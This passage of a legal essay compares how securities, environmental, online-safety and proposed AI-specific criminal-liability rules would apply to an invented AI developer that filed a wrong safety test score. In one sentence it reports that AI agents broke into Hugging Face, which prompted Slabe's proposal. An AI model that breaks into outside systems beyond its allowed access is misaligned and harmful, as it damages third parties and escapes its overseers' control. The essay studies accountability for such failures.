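In *U.S. SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit threw out the lower court's judgment and held that the SEC can recover pay from a chief executive or chief financial officer even if the misconduct was someone else's. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit Issues SOX Opinion* notes that no federal appeals court had endorsed this interpretation before, though the SEC had already relied on it in settlements.

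Jensen settled the next year. Under the final judgment in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Peter L Jensen et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2017), he agreed to repay $1,551,077 under section 304, pay a $130,000 penalty and stay out of senior roles at public companies for three years. For most purposes, he neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Judge Real, who had praised Jensen's honesty, signed the judgment. Because the settlement also covered fraud claims, it does not show how much an officer would have to repay if everyone accepted that he was innocent.

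Section 304 comes close to the punishment that Sepinwall recommends for executives who did nothing wrong, but it doesn't carry the moral blame that Hasnas objects to. The Purdue officers lost far more pay and also got criminal records.

In the invented case, the chief executive might not have to repay anything, because Section 304 requires misconduct by someone and it is unclear whether failing to read the error messages would count. A legislature could drop the misconduct requirement and make executives return pay after any serious error.

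But then the executive would lose money because her company corrected its report. The developer in the invented case filed its correction within a week. A chief executive who stood to lose a year's bonus might have asked for more time to study the problem. Outside auditors can force a company to restate its accounts, but an AI developer may be the only one who knows that its test was faulty.

The amount would also be somewhat arbitrary. Inflated revenues can directly inflate a bonus, which is a good reason to take the bonus back, but a test score that is too low helps an executive only indirectly, for example by letting the company release a model sooner. And a founder whose wealth is in unsold shares might lose almost nothing.

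### Proving that one was careful

In 1970 the Ontario city of Sault Ste. Marie hired a company called Cherokee to dispose of its garbage. Cherokee covered some freshwater springs near a creek and piled garbage on top in a steep mound that came within twenty feet of the creek. This caused pollution, and after a court convicted Cherokee, the city faced the same charge. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine for a first offense, and a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for a later one.

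In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the lower courts disagreed about whether the city had to have known of the pollution to be convicted. In the Supreme Court of Canada, Justice Brian Dickson chose a middle course. Prosecutors must prove the forbidden act beyond a reasonable doubt but need not prove a guilty mind. The accused escapes conviction by proving that, more likely than not, he took all reasonable care. Dickson called this "strict liability." He used "absolute liability" for what Americans call strict liability, and allowed it only where the legislature had made clear that it wanted guilt without fault.

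He considered two main arguments for absolute liability. The first was that it makes people more careful. He answered that there was no evidence for this, and asked whether someone who already takes every reasonable precaution is likely to take more. The second was that proving fault in every petty case would overwhelm the courts. He replied that judges already hear evidence of care when they choose a sentence, so they might as well hear it before deciding on guilt. In the DeCoster case, for example, Judge Bennett examined the two men's care at length after they had pleaded guilty.

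Dickson put the burden of proof on the accused because usually only the accused knows what precautions they took, especially in a "large and complex corporation." He thought this was fair because the alternative was to allow no defense at all. His comparison leaves out the option of making prosecutors prove negligence, as Judge Gruender wanted.

The argument also suits companies better than individuals. A head of safety who lost her job over the error might have no access to the logs and emails that would prove she had taken care, and her former employer might be content to let her take the blame.

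The Canadian rule requires less care from the accused than *Park*'s impossibility defense does, but more proof. An officer who took sensible precautions and kept good records would probably be better off in Canada.

If this defense applied to the invented case, the head of safety would probably still be guilty, because she would have to explain why nobody had read the failed attempts. The chief executive might be acquitted if she had asked how her staff checked the test and received a convincing answer. Neither could avoid liability simply by hiring an outside firm to run the test. Dickson wrote that a city cannot "slough off responsibility by contracting out the work," and he thought a large corporation that gave its industrial waste to a small, inexperienced contractor would probably be liable too.

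Critics can fairly object that this defense rewards paperwork, since writing a testing manual is easier than testing well. Dickson anticipated part of the problem by requiring an employer to prove both that it had a proper system for preventing the offense and that it took reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. A head of safety could not rely on a rule in the manual about checking for broken tools if they never asked whether anyone followed it.

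But a court still has to find out whether the system worked, and companies can fake their records, as Quality Egg did. An expert would have to compare an AI developer's paperwork with its raw test logs.

Canadian judges have found the defense hard to apply. *Due Diligence in Environmental Offences* reports that appeals courts have often overturned lower courts for getting it wrong. *The Due Diligence Defence*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, criticizes the use of hindsight, because businesses have to design their systems before they know what will go wrong. Hindsight could be a serious problem in AI cases. Once people know that a tool was broken, reading its error messages seems an obvious precaution, but the head of safety may have had many other possible faults to consider.

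The city of Sault Ste. Marie had presented no evidence of its own care, so Dickson sent the case back for a new trial.

### A manager named in advance

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager in its reply. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), that manager commits a crime if the company commits the offense of giving false information and she "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it.

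According to the law firm Kangs Solicitors, the company commits an offense only if it knows that the information is false in a material respect or is reckless about whether it is. The manager does not have to know that it is false, and she could be guilty if other senior people lied to Ofcom and she failed to set up checks that would probably have caught them.

This resembles *Park* but is much more lenient toward careful managers. It is also more lenient than the Canadian rule in one respect, because failure to take reasonable steps is part of the offense, so prosecutors ordinarily have to prove it.

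Naming a manager beforehand makes it harder for executives to blame each other. If the company names someone too junior, she can defend herself under section 110 by showing that she was not really a senior manager at the time. Prosecutors might still be able to charge somebody else. According to RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*, officers can also be liable for offenses the company commits through their consent, connivance or neglect.

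A copy of section 110 would not make the manager liable in the invented case, because the company would not have committed the offense on which the manager's guilt depends. The developer did not know its score was wrong, and nobody had consciously ignored a risk. Managers would therefore be safer from liability if their company never looked for its mistakes than if somebody looked and was ignored.

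Section 110 came into force on January 10, 2024. It is unclear whether prosecutors have charged anyone under it.

### Prosecuting the company for the harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offense that does not depend on reports. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer who studies AI liability at ERA Cambridge, wrote the piece after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Like Senators Hawley and Murphy, he wants to close the legal gap that the attack exposed.

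Slabe proposes an offense under which prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system, including by using it internally, and that the system caused harm above a statutory threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe describes the offense as negligence with the burden of proof reversed. He adapted it from a 2023 British law under which a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

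He gives several reasons not to make the offense strict. The U.S. Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare offenses and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction expresses. He argues that society loses little if strict liability deters some shipments of nuclear waste, but could lose a great deal if it deterred useful AI. He also expects a strict offense to be hard to get through a legislature.

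The argument about condemnation is the most convincing. If juries convict careful and careless companies alike, the public learns very little from a conviction, as it did from the Purdue officers' pleas. The argument about useful AI is weaker, because Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil lawsuits, which would also make careful developers pay. He would have to show that the stigma of a conviction discourages careful developers much more than damages do.

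He does accept strict liability in regulatory law for a developer that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit. An authority can easily check for both failures. He does not say how he would treat a report that arrives on time but is wrong.

Under Slabe's proposed offense, the developer in the invented case would face no charge unless the model went on to cause serious harm. If it did, the wrong score would be important evidence, because the developer had left out the stronger safeguards that its own framework required. Slabe wants such a prosecution to become a public "trial of the safeguards," but a company could avoid a trial by pleading guilty.

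The offense might therefore apply only after the people it is supposed to protect have been harmed. A developer could publish careless reports for years without breaking this law, as long as nothing terrible happened. Slabe concedes that offenses like this rarely produce convictions, but hopes that the threat will change how companies behave. Executives might also feel less threatened than Slabe expects. He writes that a conviction damages the careers and reputations of a company's officers, but Purdue's second guilty plea did not lead to charges against any of its officers.

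### The results compared

The table shows how an AI version of each design would apply to the invented case.

| Design | Who would be liable | What the authorities must prove | What the accused must prove | Penalty in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Nobody | The signer knew the report was wrong | Nothing | Up to 20 years in prison if willful |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 304 | Chief executive, if carelessness counts as misconduct | Someone's misconduct made a correction necessary | Nothing | A year's incentive pay and stock profits |
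| *Sault Ste. Marie* | Head of safety, and perhaps the chief executive | The report was false and the accused could control it | She took all reasonable care | Fine of up to $5,000 for a first offense |
| Online Safety Act, section 110 | Nobody | The company knew or was reckless, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps | Nothing, unless she claims a special defense such as not being a senior manager | Criminal penalties under section 113 |
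| Slabe's proposal | The company, but only if the model causes serious harm | The company's AI system caused the harm | It took reasonable precautions | Conviction, possibly with court supervision or withdrawal of the model |

The results would change if an employee had warned the head of safety about the broken tool and she had filed the report anyway. If she had to certify the report, she would be guilty of certifying a figure she knew was unreliable. Under a copy of section 110, the company would probably also have committed the offense, and she would be guilty if she was its named manager.

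Section 304 would have an odder result. Ignoring the warning would surely count as misconduct, so the chief executive would have to repay her bonus even if nobody had told her about the tool. The head of safety would keep hers, because the section covers only chief executives and chief financial officers.
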